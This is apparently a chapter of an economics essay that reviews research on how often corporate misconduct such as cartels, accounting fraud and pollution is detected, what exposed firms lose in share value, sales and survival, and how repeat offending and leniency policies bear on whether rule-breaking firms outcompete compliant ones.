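Investigators usually establish how long a price-fixing cartel lasted, and these lifetimes can be used to estimate the chance of detection. If the authorities find a large share of existing cartels every year, few cartels will grow old, so a long average lifetime suggests weak detection. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, applied this reasoning to conspiracies prosecuted by the US Department of Justice and calculated that the chance of indictment in a given year was at most between 13 and 17 per cent. Combe, Monnier and Legal, in *Cartels*, used the same method for Europe and got about 13 per cent. These figures are upper limits because the data contain only cartels that the authorities eventually found, and the others were presumably harder to find.

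Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, borrowed a technique from ecologists called capture-recapture. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. If a later catch of 50 fish includes 10 with tags, about a fifth of the fish in the lake have tags, so the lake holds roughly 500. Biologists have extended the method to populations that change as animals are born, die or move away.

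Ormosi treated firms as the animals and the European Commission as the trapper. Suppose the Commission catches a firm in a cartel in 1990 and again in 1992, but not in 1991. The firm must still have been catchable in 1991, so the Commission missed it that year. With enough such histories, one can estimate the yearly chance of capture and the chance that a firm remains catchable from one year to the next.

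In a 2011 working paper, Ormosi applied the method to 492 firms that the Commission had caught by 2005, of which 94 were repeat offenders. The yearly chance of capture was below 20 per cent in all but three years and often below 10 per cent. He tentatively links peaks in 1993 and 1998 to new leniency programmes in the US and Europe that promised lighter treatment to cartel members who confessed. The published version extended the data to 2009 and covered 588 firms.

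The method only works for firms that the Commission has caught at least once, so this estimate is also an upper limit. Ormosi also found that about 70 per cent of firms left the pool of catchable firms in the year after they were caught. They may have reformed, closed down or learned to hide better, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

A cartel seems much more likely to be caught than a company that misstates its earnings. A 13 to 17 per cent chance of being caught each year adds up to between 50 and 60 per cent over five years, compared with 10 to 14 per cent in the models of earnings misstatement. One likely reason is that a cartel has several members, and any of them can confess.

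Enforcement can achieve a lot even when detection is low. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, estimated that anti-cartel policy prevents about two thirds of the harm that cartels could otherwise cause. On their cautious assumptions, it prevents at least half, which is seven times the harm from the cartels that authorities detect. This implies that authorities detect about a seventh of the harm that cartels still cause. That figure doesn't independently confirm the other estimates, because Davies and colleagues used existing research to calibrate theirs.

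### Inside three large companies

Companies' internal investigations find many violations that never become public. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) uses confidential files from three Fortune 500 companies, which had about 96,000 employees each on average. In 2017, the companies' own investigators confirmed an average of 128 violations per company: 18 cases of bribery, 16 of accounting fraud and 94 of other misconduct, such as environmental violations and abuses of workers' rights. Violation Tracker, the broadest public database of penalties, listed an average of two. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* reproduces long extracts from the paper.

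Three companies that volunteered their files may not be typical, so Soltes checked the total against figures from NAVEX, the largest provider of corporate hotlines. Firms using its hotlines received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, which would mean 1,344 a year at a company of 96,000. About 18.5 per cent of reports concerned corporate misconduct, and investigators confirmed half of the reports they received. That gives about 124 confirmed cases a year, close to the 128 in the files.

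Two in 128 is not a reliable estimate of a company's chance of public exposure. Many of these cases may involve one employee or office acting against the company's wishes, and a bribe by a regional salesman is much less serious than a fraud run from head office. The files also omit violations the investigators missed, probably including any that senior managers ordered and hid from them. Still, they show that a company can know about dozens of violations a year without the public hearing of them. According to Soltes, company leaders often choose not to tell regulators.

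### When the local newspaper closes

*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2021) studied what happens when detection falls. It followed 10,647 factories, shops, mines and other sites belonging to listed US companies from 2000 to 2017. It compared the change in violations at sites near a local newspaper closure with the change over the same period at sites elsewhere, including sites owned by the same company. In the three years after a closure, the number of violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent.

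Heese and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that a town's decline caused both the newspaper closure and the rise in violations. The increase was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper and at sites of larger or more heavily covered companies, which had more press attention to lose. Violations also rose after closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers for reasons unrelated to misconduct by local companies.

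The 1.1 per cent rise is small, but it counts only violations that one of 44 federal agencies discovered and penalised. If agencies find fewer violations once the local reporters have gone, the true increase is larger. Releases of toxic substances, which are measured whether or not an agency imposes a penalty, also rose. Penalties rose much faster than the number of violations, which suggests the violations became more serious. Becker's theory predicts that firms will break more rules when they are less likely to be caught, and here they did so after only one of the many groups that watch them had gone.

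### Which violations pay at these odds

A violation stops being profitable when the loss from being caught equals the gain divided by the probability of detection. Competition economists use this loss as a benchmark for fines, as *Probability of cartel detection an application to the peruvian case* (2026) explains. If an estimate gives a yearly probability, the gain must also be for one year, because the firm takes the same gamble each year.

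| Estimate | Violation | Probability of detection | Loss needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Fraud at large US companies | At most 33% per fraud | At least 3 times the total gain |
| Alawadhi and colleagues | Financial misrepresentation, punished by regulators | 3.5% per violation | 29 times the total gain |
| Zakolyukina | Misstated earnings | 2.95% a year | 34 times one year's gain |
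| Celentano and colleagues | Inflated profits | 2.1% a year | 48 times one year's gain |
| Bryant and Eckard | Price fixing in the US | At most 13–17% a year | At least 6–8 times one year's gain |

In the earlier example, the firm that skipped safety checks had a one-third chance of exposure and would break even if exposure led to a loss of 30 per cent of a year's revenue. If the chance were 14 per cent, the break-even loss would be about 72 per cent of a year's revenue, and if it were 3.5 per cent, nearly three years' revenue.

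An estimate of the expected loss from cheating must use a probability and a loss that refer to the same event. Alawadhi and colleagues' 3.5 per cent is the chance of an official sanction, so it should be multiplied by the losses of sanctioned firms. A firm exposed by shareholders or journalists may lose customers and cheap credit without being sanctioned, so using 3.5 per cent for every kind of exposure makes cheating look far safer than it is.

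Misstating earnings could also be worthwhile for a chief executive even if the expected result is a loss for shareholders. Zakolyukina estimates that the penalty costs a chief executive 8.53 per cent of retirement wealth on average. Even if everyone caught paid that much, a 14 per cent chance of detection over five years would make the expected cost about 1.2 per cent of that wealth.

None of these estimates covers tax evasion, unpaid wages or illegal pollution, although these cut a firm's costs directly and so matter most to the claim that rule-breakers undercut their rivals. Ormosi suggested using capture-recapture for tax evasion and corruption, but the method needs many repeat offenders. Heese and colleagues' data on safety, labour and environmental violations show how violations changed, but not what share stayed hidden. The US government doesn't measure rates of corporate crime, according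 to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, which uses reports of suspicious transactions, consumer complaints and whistleblower tips as stand-ins. All three had risen over the previous decade, but a rise in complaints may mean more crime or more willingness to complain.

The odds of detection could differ greatly between types of violation. An underpaid worker can check a payslip but may be afraid to report the employer, while people living downstream of a factory may never learn that their water is polluted. Applying the one-third estimate for fraud at large listed companies to a small contractor that underpays its staff is therefore little better than guessing.

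## What share prices show about the cost of being caught

Detection estimates give only p, the chance of being caught. The loss that follows, L, is easier to measure for companies with traded shares, because investors price those shares every day. If investors expect a scandal to cost a company $50 million in fines and lost customers, its market value should fall by about $50 million when the news comes out.

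### How an event study works

The difficulty is that share prices move all the time for other reasons. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, deal with this in the standard way. They find the day on which investors learned of the misconduct, then use the previous 260 days of trading to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market:

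expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1 per cent on the day of the news. The expected return is then −1.2 per cent. If the share falls by 6 per cent, the abnormal return is −4.8 per cent, a loss of $48 million for a company worth $1 billion.

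Armour and colleagues add up each company's abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after, in case the news leaked or investors needed time to digest it. They then average the totals over many companies, so that unrelated news about any one of them mostly cancels out. If newspapers had been hinting at a scandal for months, some of the loss came before this window and is not counted. A longer window would include more of the loss but also more unrelated news.

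To get from the total loss to the reputational penalty, researchers subtract whatever they can explain in other ways:

reputational penalty = total loss − legal penalties − correction of the accounts

When a company is caught inflating its accounts, part of the fall in its share price only removes the inflation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) illustrates this with a debt-free company that has $100 of assets and that investors value at 1.5 times its assets, or $150. Its managers overstate the assets by $10, so its value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, the value should fall by $15 even if nobody fines the company or stops dealing with it. Shareholders of an honest company would never have had that $15, so losing it is not a punishment.

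### The cost of cooking the books

Karpoff and colleagues applied this method to all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, and regulators fined just 47 of them directly. The companies lost much more in share value. Among the 384 with enough data, abnormal returns on days with news of the case added up to an average loss of 38 per cent.

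Fines and settlements made up 8.8 per cent of the total dollar loss, and the correction of the accounts made up 24.5 per cent. The remaining two thirds was the reputational penalty, which was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08. Legal penalties made up 36 cents of the $3.08. At those rates, the company in the example would fall from $165 to about $104, while an honest company with the same assets would still be worth $150.

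The reputational penalty is a remainder, so it also contains every cost the researchers did not measure. Karpoff and colleagues checked some of these. If each company had spent as much on lawyers as it paid in fines and settlements, the reputational penalty would still be more than 6.5 times the legal penalties. They also increased the correction of the accounts by half, and the reputational penalty was still more than five times the legal penalties.

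A harder problem is that investors may have paid 1.5 times assets because the false accounts made the company look as if it was growing. Once they know it isn't, they may pay only 1.05 times its real assets of $100, and the company's value drops to $105 even if no customers leave. Raising the correction by half doesn't account for this, because it revalues only the fictitious $10 of assets and not the real $100. Some of what the study calls lost reputation is therefore probably investors learning that the business was worse than they thought, although an alternative calculation based on restated earnings gave an even larger reputational penalty.

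Some evidence suggests that real reputational damage explains part of the loss. Klein and Leffler's model implies that trust matters most where buyers can't check what they are getting. The reputational penalty made up a larger part of the loss at companies that spent money on research or had many intangible assets, though the statistical evidence for both was fairly weak. It was also larger at companies with heavy debts or in bankruptcy. Lenders may have charged those companies more after the scandal, or investors may have discovered how close the companies were to failing.

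Even a penalty this large may not deter a company that is unlikely to be caught. Alawadhi and colleagues put the chance of an official sanction at 3.5 per cent, which would make the expected cost about 11 cents for each dollar of inflated value. That figure leaves out losses at companies exposed without a sanction. If one fraud in three came to light, and every exposed company lost as much as the sanctioned ones, the expected cost would be about a dollar. The actual expected cost is presumably between these two figures.

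Shareholders benefit from inflated value only if someone sells at the inflated price. If a company sells new shares amounting to a fifth of its stock, its existing shareholders gain roughly 20 cents per dollar of inflated value. That is above the lower estimate of the cost and far below the higher one, so these figures don't show whether such a fraud is profitable.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

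Bad news about an American case comes out over years, so Karpoff and colleagues had to add up losses from several announcements. The loss was easier to measure in Britain, where between 2001 and 2011 financial regulators normally announced a case only after they had finished investigating and set the fine, and investors rarely sued. Armour and colleagues could therefore measure the whole loss around a single date, with the penalty already known. They started with 341 cases and kept 40, after dropping those that involved individuals or unlisted companies and those in which news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain or other news could have affected the share price.

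Shares fell by an average of 1.68 per cent over the three days. Fines and compensation came to 0.27 per cent of the companies' value, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41 per cent. The study's main finding is that reputational losses are nearly nine times the size of the fines. That holds for fines alone, which averaged 0.15 per cent. The study's conclusion applies the same multiple to fines and compensation together, but its own averages give a multiple of about five.

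The average combines very different results, depending on who was harmed. In 26 cases the misconduct harmed customers or investors, for instance through the mis-selling of savings policies, and shares fell by 2.62 per cent. In the other 14 it harmed outsiders, mostly through weak checks against money laundering or a failure to report trades, and shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24 per cent, even though the fines were larger relative to company value.

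With only 14 cases, the data are still compatible with a true loss of around 2 per cent. The contrast narrowed but persisted when Armour and colleagues widened the sample to 80 by putting back listed companies whose cases had leaked or coincided with other news. They also considered whether investors were reacting to the end of a profitable practice rather than to lost trust. If so, share prices should have fallen more after misconduct that clearly raised profits, like mis-selling, than after failures such as poor protection of customers' data, but they didn't.

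Pollution is a more important test, because obeying environmental law is expensive and the victims are often strangers to the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and first reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69 per cent on average.

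In the 148 cases with data on penalties, the legal costs came to 2.26 per cent of the company's value, but the shares lost only 0.62 per cent, perhaps because investors already expected part of these costs. The reputational penalty was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the fall in the share price tracked the size of the eventual fine or damage award rather than the type of harm.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the study in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed its results. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average, even though public concern about pollution has grown since 2000. Fines had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them.

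Investors do react to a much wider range of scandals. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct and found market value losses of up to $89.78 million. A fall in value can reflect expected fines and lawsuits as well as damage to reputation. In Japan, according to Griffith University's *When scandal doesn’t hurt enough*, investors tend to overlook a single scandal and demand higher returns only after several within a short period.

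A firm caught polluting can expect to pay the legal penalty and little else, as the models of Klein and Leffler and of Shapiro imply. Whether such rules are worth breaking therefore depends almost entirely on the law.

### Why the published losses are too large

Most published event studies of financial crime find that share prices fall, but journals may favour such results. Suppose the true loss is 2 per cent and many researchers study it with small, noisy samples. By chance, some find a loss of 6 per cent and others find none. If only the striking results are published, the average published loss will be too large. Event studies are especially prone to this bias because a researcher can try several time windows around the news and report the one with the clearest effect.

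In *Financial crime and punishment*, De Batz and Kočenda (2024) tested for this bias by pooling 480 estimates from 111 studies, which cover about 32,500 disclosures of financial crime in 17 countries. The average estimate was a share-price loss of 4.8 per cent over a window of about four days.

De Batz and Kočenda tested for publication bias by comparing precise estimates with imprecise ones. Without the bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the precise ones. They found a lopsided scatter, with few studies reporting gains or small losses. The less precise an estimate was, the larger the loss it tended to show. Extending that relationship to a perfectly precise study gives an estimate of the loss without the bias.

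The corrected loss is about 0.5 per cent a day, or 2.1 per cent over the average window. Correcting the losses over the whole window, without first converting them to daily figures, gives 1.3 per cent. This explains why the paper says the published losses are exaggerated by more than three times, although 4.8 is only a little over twice 2.1.

The correction reduces the reputational penalty proportionally more than the total loss. If fines cost a company 1 per cent of its value, a total loss of 4.8 per cent implies a reputational penalty 3.8 times the fine, while a total loss of 2.1 per cent implies a penalty only 1.1 times the fine. A multiple of seven or nine from a single study may therefore be far too high as a general rule.

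But the corrected average mixes very different offences. The daily loss was about 0.95 per cent for accounting fraud and 0.35 per cent for broader samples of securities violations. Losses were also more than twice as large in the United States as elsewhere. Small studies may find larger losses because they look at worse scandals, which could show up as bias in the test. De Batz and Kočenda allowed for 22 differences between studies, such as country and type of crime, and the bias barely shrank. But the corrected loss ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent a day, depending on which standard of quality they used to give some studies priority.

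It would be wrong, then, to cut the 38 per cent loss in the 2008 study in the same proportion. Karpoff and colleagues counted every federal case of its kind over 25 years, so they had little room to choose convenient ones. They also added up the losses from several announcements, whereas most of the pooled estimates cover a few days around one. Their sample is biased in a different way, because a crash in the share price can itself attract the regulator's attention. Companies under SEC action have therefore probably lost more than the typical company caught misreporting.

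### When misreporting pays the executive

Some offenders come out ahead even though the average offender loses. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2020), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, found that 32.9 per cent of the people they studied gained overall from misconduct that was discovered. If the chance of detection is 31 per cent, more than half would have gained in expectation. An earlier version of this result, from a 2018 working paper by the same researchers, is often repeated. It found that 55 per cent would gain at a detection probability of 25 per cent.

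These are gains to top managers, not to their companies. In the working paper, Amiram and colleagues counted three benefits for each executive: bonuses and similar pay during the period of misconduct, profits from selling shares and options, and the rise in value of shares the executive still held. The costs were the fall in value of those shares after exposure, the earnings lost by fired executives (less what they earned in new jobs), and any fines. The average gain was $10.1 million and the average cost $26.7 million. On those averages, misreporting pays if the chance of being caught is below about 38 per cent.

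Some of their assumptions make misconduct look more profitable than it is. They treat all bonus pay and all profits from share sales in the period as proceeds of the misconduct, though an honest executive would have earned some of that money too. They exclude executives under criminal investigation, who may face prison, and they do not count the harm from disgrace. The sample also includes people who may have done nothing wrong. For accounting restatements, the researchers assume that the chief executive and finance chief were responsible, and many of the lawsuits ended in dismissal. When the dismissed lawsuits are left out, the share of executives in the lawsuit group who gained falls from 24.1 to 14.0 per cent.

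However, the researchers chose cases in which the share price had fallen sharply. The 100 restatements in their sample had an average abnormal return of −16.2 per cent, compared with −0.57 per cent for all restatements. An executive whose company corrects its accounts without attracting much attention loses far less on his shares and is probably more likely to keep his job.

Misreporting may therefore persist even where it makes companies weaker, which gives no support to the claim that rule-breaking companies displace honest ones.

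### What a fall in the share price leaves out

An event study compares a company's value just after exposure with its value a few days earlier. The selection argument depends on comparing the company with a rival that kept the rules, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose two companies are each worth $100 million. One keeps the rules and stays at that value. The other breaks a rule, invests the savings and grows until it is worth $160 million. Exposure then cuts its value by a quarter, to $120 million. An event study would show a loss of $40 million, but the company is still worth $20 million more than its rival, and its shareholders keep any dividends they received.

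Share prices before exposure can't show the benefit of breaking a rule either, because investors don't know which profits are illegal. Price changes when a government announces that enforcement will stop are a better guide, and researchers studied them when the US government paused enforcement of its foreign bribery law in 2025.

Share prices also leave out the losses of rule-abiding rivals. If a compliant company lost contracts to a cheat for ten years before the scandal, the cheat's share price does not reflect that damage. When the news breaks, the compliant company's shares might rise because customers switch to it, or fall because investors start to suspect the whole industry, but neither movement measures the contracts it lost earlier. Rivals that have already closed have no share price, and neither do the small contractors and private firms in trades where underpaying staff is a common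 way to win work.

A fall in the share price also does not show whether a company will survive. Of the 384 companies in the 2008 study, 190 failed or left the stock market before their cases ended, and the researchers could not measure their losses after trading stopped. Some of them may already have been failing when they falsified their accounts. For the 194 that survived, the loss fell first on shareholders. A company whose shares drop by 38 per cent still has its factories, staff and contracts the next day, and it can go on competing if its lenders continue to finance it.

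## Survival, sales and repeat offending after exposure

Companies usually survive exposure. Most large ones stay in business after a court or regulator rules against them, though some have weaker sales and profits, and many offend again. Accounting fraud is the main exception. More than a quarter of the US companies that the SEC accused of it failed during the case or soon after, about twice the rate among similar companies with no known fraud. But some of them were already in trouble before they falsified their accounts.

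### Repeat offenders among the largest companies

In *White Collar Crime* (1949), the criminologist Edwin Sutherland counted the rulings that courts and regulatory commissions had made against the 70 largest industrial and trading corporations in the United States. Sixty-eight of them had at least two rulings against them. Two rulings are not many for a company that has operated for decades, but Sutherland concluded that official procedures had done little to reform these companies or deter others.

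He also thought that the rulings greatly understated the problem, because in many industries practically every firm broke the same law. Where he was right, there were almost no compliant firms to undercut. Rule-breakers could have driven the compliant firms out, but compliant firms could also have copied the practice, or every firm could have broken the rule from the start.

Offenders seldom lost standing among other businessmen either. Sutherland's example is Leonor Loree, chairman of a railway company that planned to buy shares in another railway. According to an official complaint, Loree first bought 14,000 of the shares for himself and made $144,707 when he sold them. He gave the profit to his company only when a lawsuit was about to begin. After this became public, the New York Chamber of Commerce elected him president.

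*Corporate Crime* (Clinard and Yeager, 1980) covers a much shorter period, using the actions that 24 federal agencies brought or concluded in 1975 and 1976 against 582 of the largest US companies. More than 60 per cent of the companies faced at least one action. Of the 477 manufacturers, 300 faced at least one, with an average of 4.8 each, and one company faced 62.

Eighty-three manufacturers, or 17 per cent, faced five or more actions. They accounted for at least about 40 per cent of all the actions, since no other manufacturer faced more than four. Many violations were minor, such as missing paperwork, but about a quarter of the manufacturers had two or more that the researchers rated as moderate or serious. Nearly half of all violations came from the oil refining, motor vehicle and drug industries.

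The punishments were mild. More than 80 per cent of fines were $5,000 or less. Sixteen executives from the 582 companies served prison terms, averaging 37 days.

Clinard and Yeager found some encouragement in the remaining 40 per cent of companies, which had faced no action. They thought this showed that a giant corporation can compete without breaking the law. But two years is a short period, and a clean record often means only that nobody investigated. Clinard and Yeager themselves thought their sources missed at least a third of government actions.

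Neither study can show how often exposure ruins a company, because both started from lists of the largest corporations, and a company that a scandal had destroyed would not have been on the list. They do show that a company can have a record of violations and still be very large. Size may also explain part of the record, because a company with hundreds of sites has more rules to follow and more inspectors who could notice violations.

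### Sales and profits after a conviction

Baucus and Baucus (1997), in *Paying the piper*, found that convicted companies had lower profits, measured by accounting returns, over the five years after conviction. Their sales growth also slowed, but only from the third year to the fifth. Customers on long contracts may have needed time to leave, or the companies may have invested less once their profits fell. A conviction may also have been an early sign of bad management that would have hurt sales anyway.

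The seriousness of the offence made no difference to how customers, lenders and other outsiders treated the company. This doesn't contradict the share-price studies in which harm to customers cost more than harm to strangers, because those studies compared who was harmed, not how serious the offence was. If a small offence damages a company's business as much as a big one, a calculating firm has a reason to prefer the big one. Outsiders did react strongly to multiple convictions, but lost profits did not deter companies from breaking the law again.

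In Japan, by contrast, profits fell after a scandal, but the fall became smaller as a company's scandals accumulated, according to a study of 895 scandals at 319 companies between 1995 and 2018. In a summary for Griffith University, Akimov, Morita and Omura attribute the lower profits to customers buying less or going elsewhere. They suggest the effect shrinks because public attention fades, customers lack alternatives, or people come to regard misconduct as normal. The customers most willing to leave may also have left after the first scandal.

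Japanese investors demand higher returns after a run of scandals, but this may cost a company little, because many Japanese companies rely more on loans than on shares. The US and Japanese results are not strictly comparable, since the US study covers convictions and the Japanese study covers scandals of all kinds.

Companies can also win back some goodwill by replacing their leader. *Consequences of repeated misconduct* argues that outsiders judge new admissions of misconduct more favorably under a new leader, presumably because they see the admissions as part of a clean-up. This costs shareholders little, and they keep whatever the misconduct earned.

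### Arthur Andersen and the "corporate death penalty"

Many lawyers and officials believe that a criminal conviction can kill a company, and their main example is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. In June 2002 a Houston jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its work for Enron. Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited* reports that Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed it, and that about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. By the time the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, the firm was defunct, according to *Significant Meaninglessness*.

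The case made prosecutors cautious. The Department of Justice often offers large companies a deferred prosecution agreement instead. The company accepts conditions such as a fine and a compliance programme, and prosecutors drop the charges if it meets them.

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. He says nobody had checked this before. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the counts from an early draft of his paper. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange. Another 11 had merged or been sold on favourable terms. The other four had failed, but Markoff judged that none did so because of the conviction.

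Andersen was unusual because its business depended on people trusting it to check accounts, and a conviction for destroying accounting documents ruins that trust. Ainslie points out that it also had other crises in 2001. Markoff accepts that some companies are vulnerable in this way, and proposes that prosecutors reserve deferred prosecution agreements for cases where a conviction would threaten the company's core business.

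Markoff's result has a selection problem. If prosecutors spared the companies they thought a conviction would put out of business, the convicted ones were bound to look robust. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) found that companies with deferred prosecution or similar agreements had lower share returns over the next one to three years than prosecuted companies, and that their sales and staff numbers fell relative to those of prosecuted companies. The agreements may be more damaging than they look, or prosecutors may have offered them to companies that were already weaker. If those companies were already weaker, Markoff's sample is too healthy to show what a conviction would do to a fragile company.

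The 51 companies are also a small part of the total. Markoff's database contained 2,163 corporate convictions and guilty pleas since 2000 at the time the University of Virginia described it. Most of those companies were presumably private, and a conviction may well put a small contractor out of business if it depends on a single licence.

Several things could explain why large companies survive so easily. Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, point out that US law makes a company criminally liable for crimes by even its most junior employees, including those who disobeyed orders, so a conviction can concern a tiny part of the business. They also argue that a company can reform itself equally well with or without a conviction, so the conviction alone gives customers little reason to leave. Management researchers have consistently found that convictions have negligible effects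 on shareholder wealth, according to *Reexamining the Cost of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions*. Investors have often known about the misconduct for years by the time of the verdict. The negligible effects are compatible with the falling profits that Baucus and Baucus measured, because investors may have allowed for the falls when the scandal broke.

### Why accounting fraud looks deadlier

The results are much worse for companies that falsified their accounts. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined all the companies the researchers could identify as targets of SEC accounting fraud allegations between 1998 and 2007, 347 in total. COSO, a body sponsored by US accounting organisations, commissioned the study. The researchers compared 311 of the companies with similar ones that faced no fraud allegation, from the last year of the fraud until two years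 after the SEC's final published action.

| Outcome | Companies accused of fraud | Similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, liquidation or other failure | 28% | 13% |
| Forced removal from a stock exchange | 47% | 20% |
| Sale of major assets | 62% | 31% |
| Departure of the chief executive | 82% | 47% |

The type of offence explains part of the contrast with Markoff's companies. A manufacturer convicted of dumping waste usually has honest accounts and a working business, so its bank has no new reason to doubt that it can repay a loan. By contrast, a company that falsifies its accounts misleads its lenders. Once the fraud is exposed, they may refuse to renew loans they would never have made on the true figures, and a company that depended on those loans runs out of cash.

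The frauds also often began at weak companies. Before the fraud, median revenue was just under $100 million, median net income was only $875,000, and at least a quarter of the companies were losing money. Hiding a deteriorating business was among the motives the SEC cited most often. Beasley and colleagues say the higher failure rate probably reflects both the trouble that led companies to cheat and the consequences of exposure. Their figures can't separate the two, because the comparison companies may not have been in equal trouble at the start. Some of the bankruptcies may also have come before the SEC's case and prompted it, since the comparison begins in the last year of the fraud.

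Successful companies break the law too. Mishina, Johnson-Dykes and Pollack (2010), in *Why “Good” Firms do Bad Things*, studied manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Those that had beaten their own targets or outsiders' expectations were more likely to act illegally. The researchers blame overconfidence and the fear of losing what the company has gained. In Clinard and Yeager's data, companies under financial strain did tend to commit more violations, but no financial measure predicted violations well. So the share of exposed firms that fail in a follow-up study will depend partly on whether the study starts with small companies that had false accounts or large ones that committed other offences.

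Suppose exposure caused the entire 15-percentage-point difference in failure rates, which is a generous assumption. If one fraud in three comes to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for large companies, and every exposed company fared as badly as these, committing fraud would add 5 points to a company's risk of failure. If regulators punish only 3.5 per cent of violations, as Alawadhi and colleagues estimated, it would add about half a point. A company that expects to fail without new loans would be rational to accept that risk if it cared only about survival. Exposure removes some fraudulent companies, but it is too rare to rid a market of them.

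### Dismissed staff and the firms that rehire them

Exposure removes people more reliably than it removes companies. In the COSO data, chief executives and finance chiefs left about 80 per cent of the accused companies, compared with roughly half of similar companies. Prosecutors indicted 21 per cent of the chief executives and convicted about two thirds of those. These departures could help stop repeat offending if misconduct depends on particular people and they don't get similar jobs elsewhere.

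Financial advisers are a test case because their misconduct goes on a public record that follows them between employers. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to track all registered advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, such as a dispute in which a client won compensation, and the share was above 15 per cent at some of the largest firms. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

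About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterwards. Of those, 44 per cent found work at another firm in the industry within a year, so roughly 70 of every 100 offenders were still working as advisers a year later. The firms that hired them tended to pay less and to already employ more past offenders.

Egan and colleagues conclude that some firms specialise in misconduct. Misconduct was most common at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with many elderly people, high incomes and low levels of education. Their explanation is that some clients never check an adviser's record, though checking is free, while others check and pay for a clean reputation. Klein and Leffler's model assumed that all customers learn of any cheating at once. If only some do, honest and dishonest firms can both keep part of the market.

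This evidence counts against the simple selection argument, because neither kind of firm drives out the other. It does support the premise that rule-breaking persists in the firms that have it, even as individual advisers come and go. But it comes from one industry with an unusually good public register. In trades without one, a new employer is less likely to learn why a candidate left their last job.

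### What rivals gain from a scandal

Exposure could still help compliant firms if they took the offender's customers. Shi's doctoral thesis, *The Ripple Effects of Financial Misconduct* (2021), studies how competitors respond when an industry leader's fraud becomes public. Close competitors spent more on advertising than comparable firms did, but their profit margins fell. Shi interprets this as rivals deliberately cutting prices to win customers while the leader is too weak to respond, although the data don't include prices.

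Rivals competed more aggressively when they were large and had little debt, and when the exposed leader had a lot of debt. The effect appeared mainly in industries with customised products, where customers find it hard to switch suppliers. A compliant firm that has spent years matching a rule-breaker's prices is unlikely to be rich and free of debt when the scandal comes. The gains may go to whichever rival stayed financially strong, and there is no evidence in the data that this rival obeyed the law.

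A scandal also hurts firms that had no part in it. Shi found that for about two years, investors demanded higher returns from close competitors of exposed S&P 500 companies, presumably because they trusted the whole industry's accounts less. Suppliers of an exposed company were less likely than similar firms to survive the next three years. Over ten years, however, they were more likely to survive and had more major customers. Losing faith in one large customer seems to have led them to stop depending on it.

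### Leniency for companies that confess

Some recent US policies further reduce the penalties companies face when their misconduct is exposed. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, whose model showed that discounts for confession can make misconduct more profitable, describe one in a 2026 article for CLS Blue Sky Blog. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which covers Wall Street, has announced a programme for financial crimes under which a company that reports itself and cooperates pays no financial penalty, gets no outside monitor and avoids prosecution. The programme applies even when the authorities have already detected the misconduct and newspapers have reported it.

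Leniency is harder to defend when the facts are already in the newspapers. The usual defence is that it brings out violations nobody would otherwise find, but in these cases prosecutors give up the penalty mostly in return for help with the investigation. Companies also often earn a discount for having a compliance programme. The researchers' model assumes that these programmes raise the chance of detection, but a company that sets one up for show gets the discount while its risk of being caught stays the same.

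Markoff would rather prosecutors convicted more companies, and his draft says deferred agreements "have spectacularly failed at preventing corporate recidivism". But the convicted companies in the study by Baucus and Baucus also reoffended, despite their lower profits. A conviction does at least allow a court to impose a fine large enough to matter. Without a legal penalty, a company has only its customers, lenders and investors to fear, and in Japan customers reacted less with each new scandal.

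## Rules that bind some firms and not their rivals

Governments sometimes bind the companies of one country or county and leave their competitors alone, which gives researchers a better way to estimate the cost of following a rule. If the rule is expensive to follow, the companies it binds should fall behind once it takes effect, and their competitors should gain. Studies of companies caught breaking rules don't measure this cost, because they compare an offender with its own past or with similar firms that may be hiding offences of their own.

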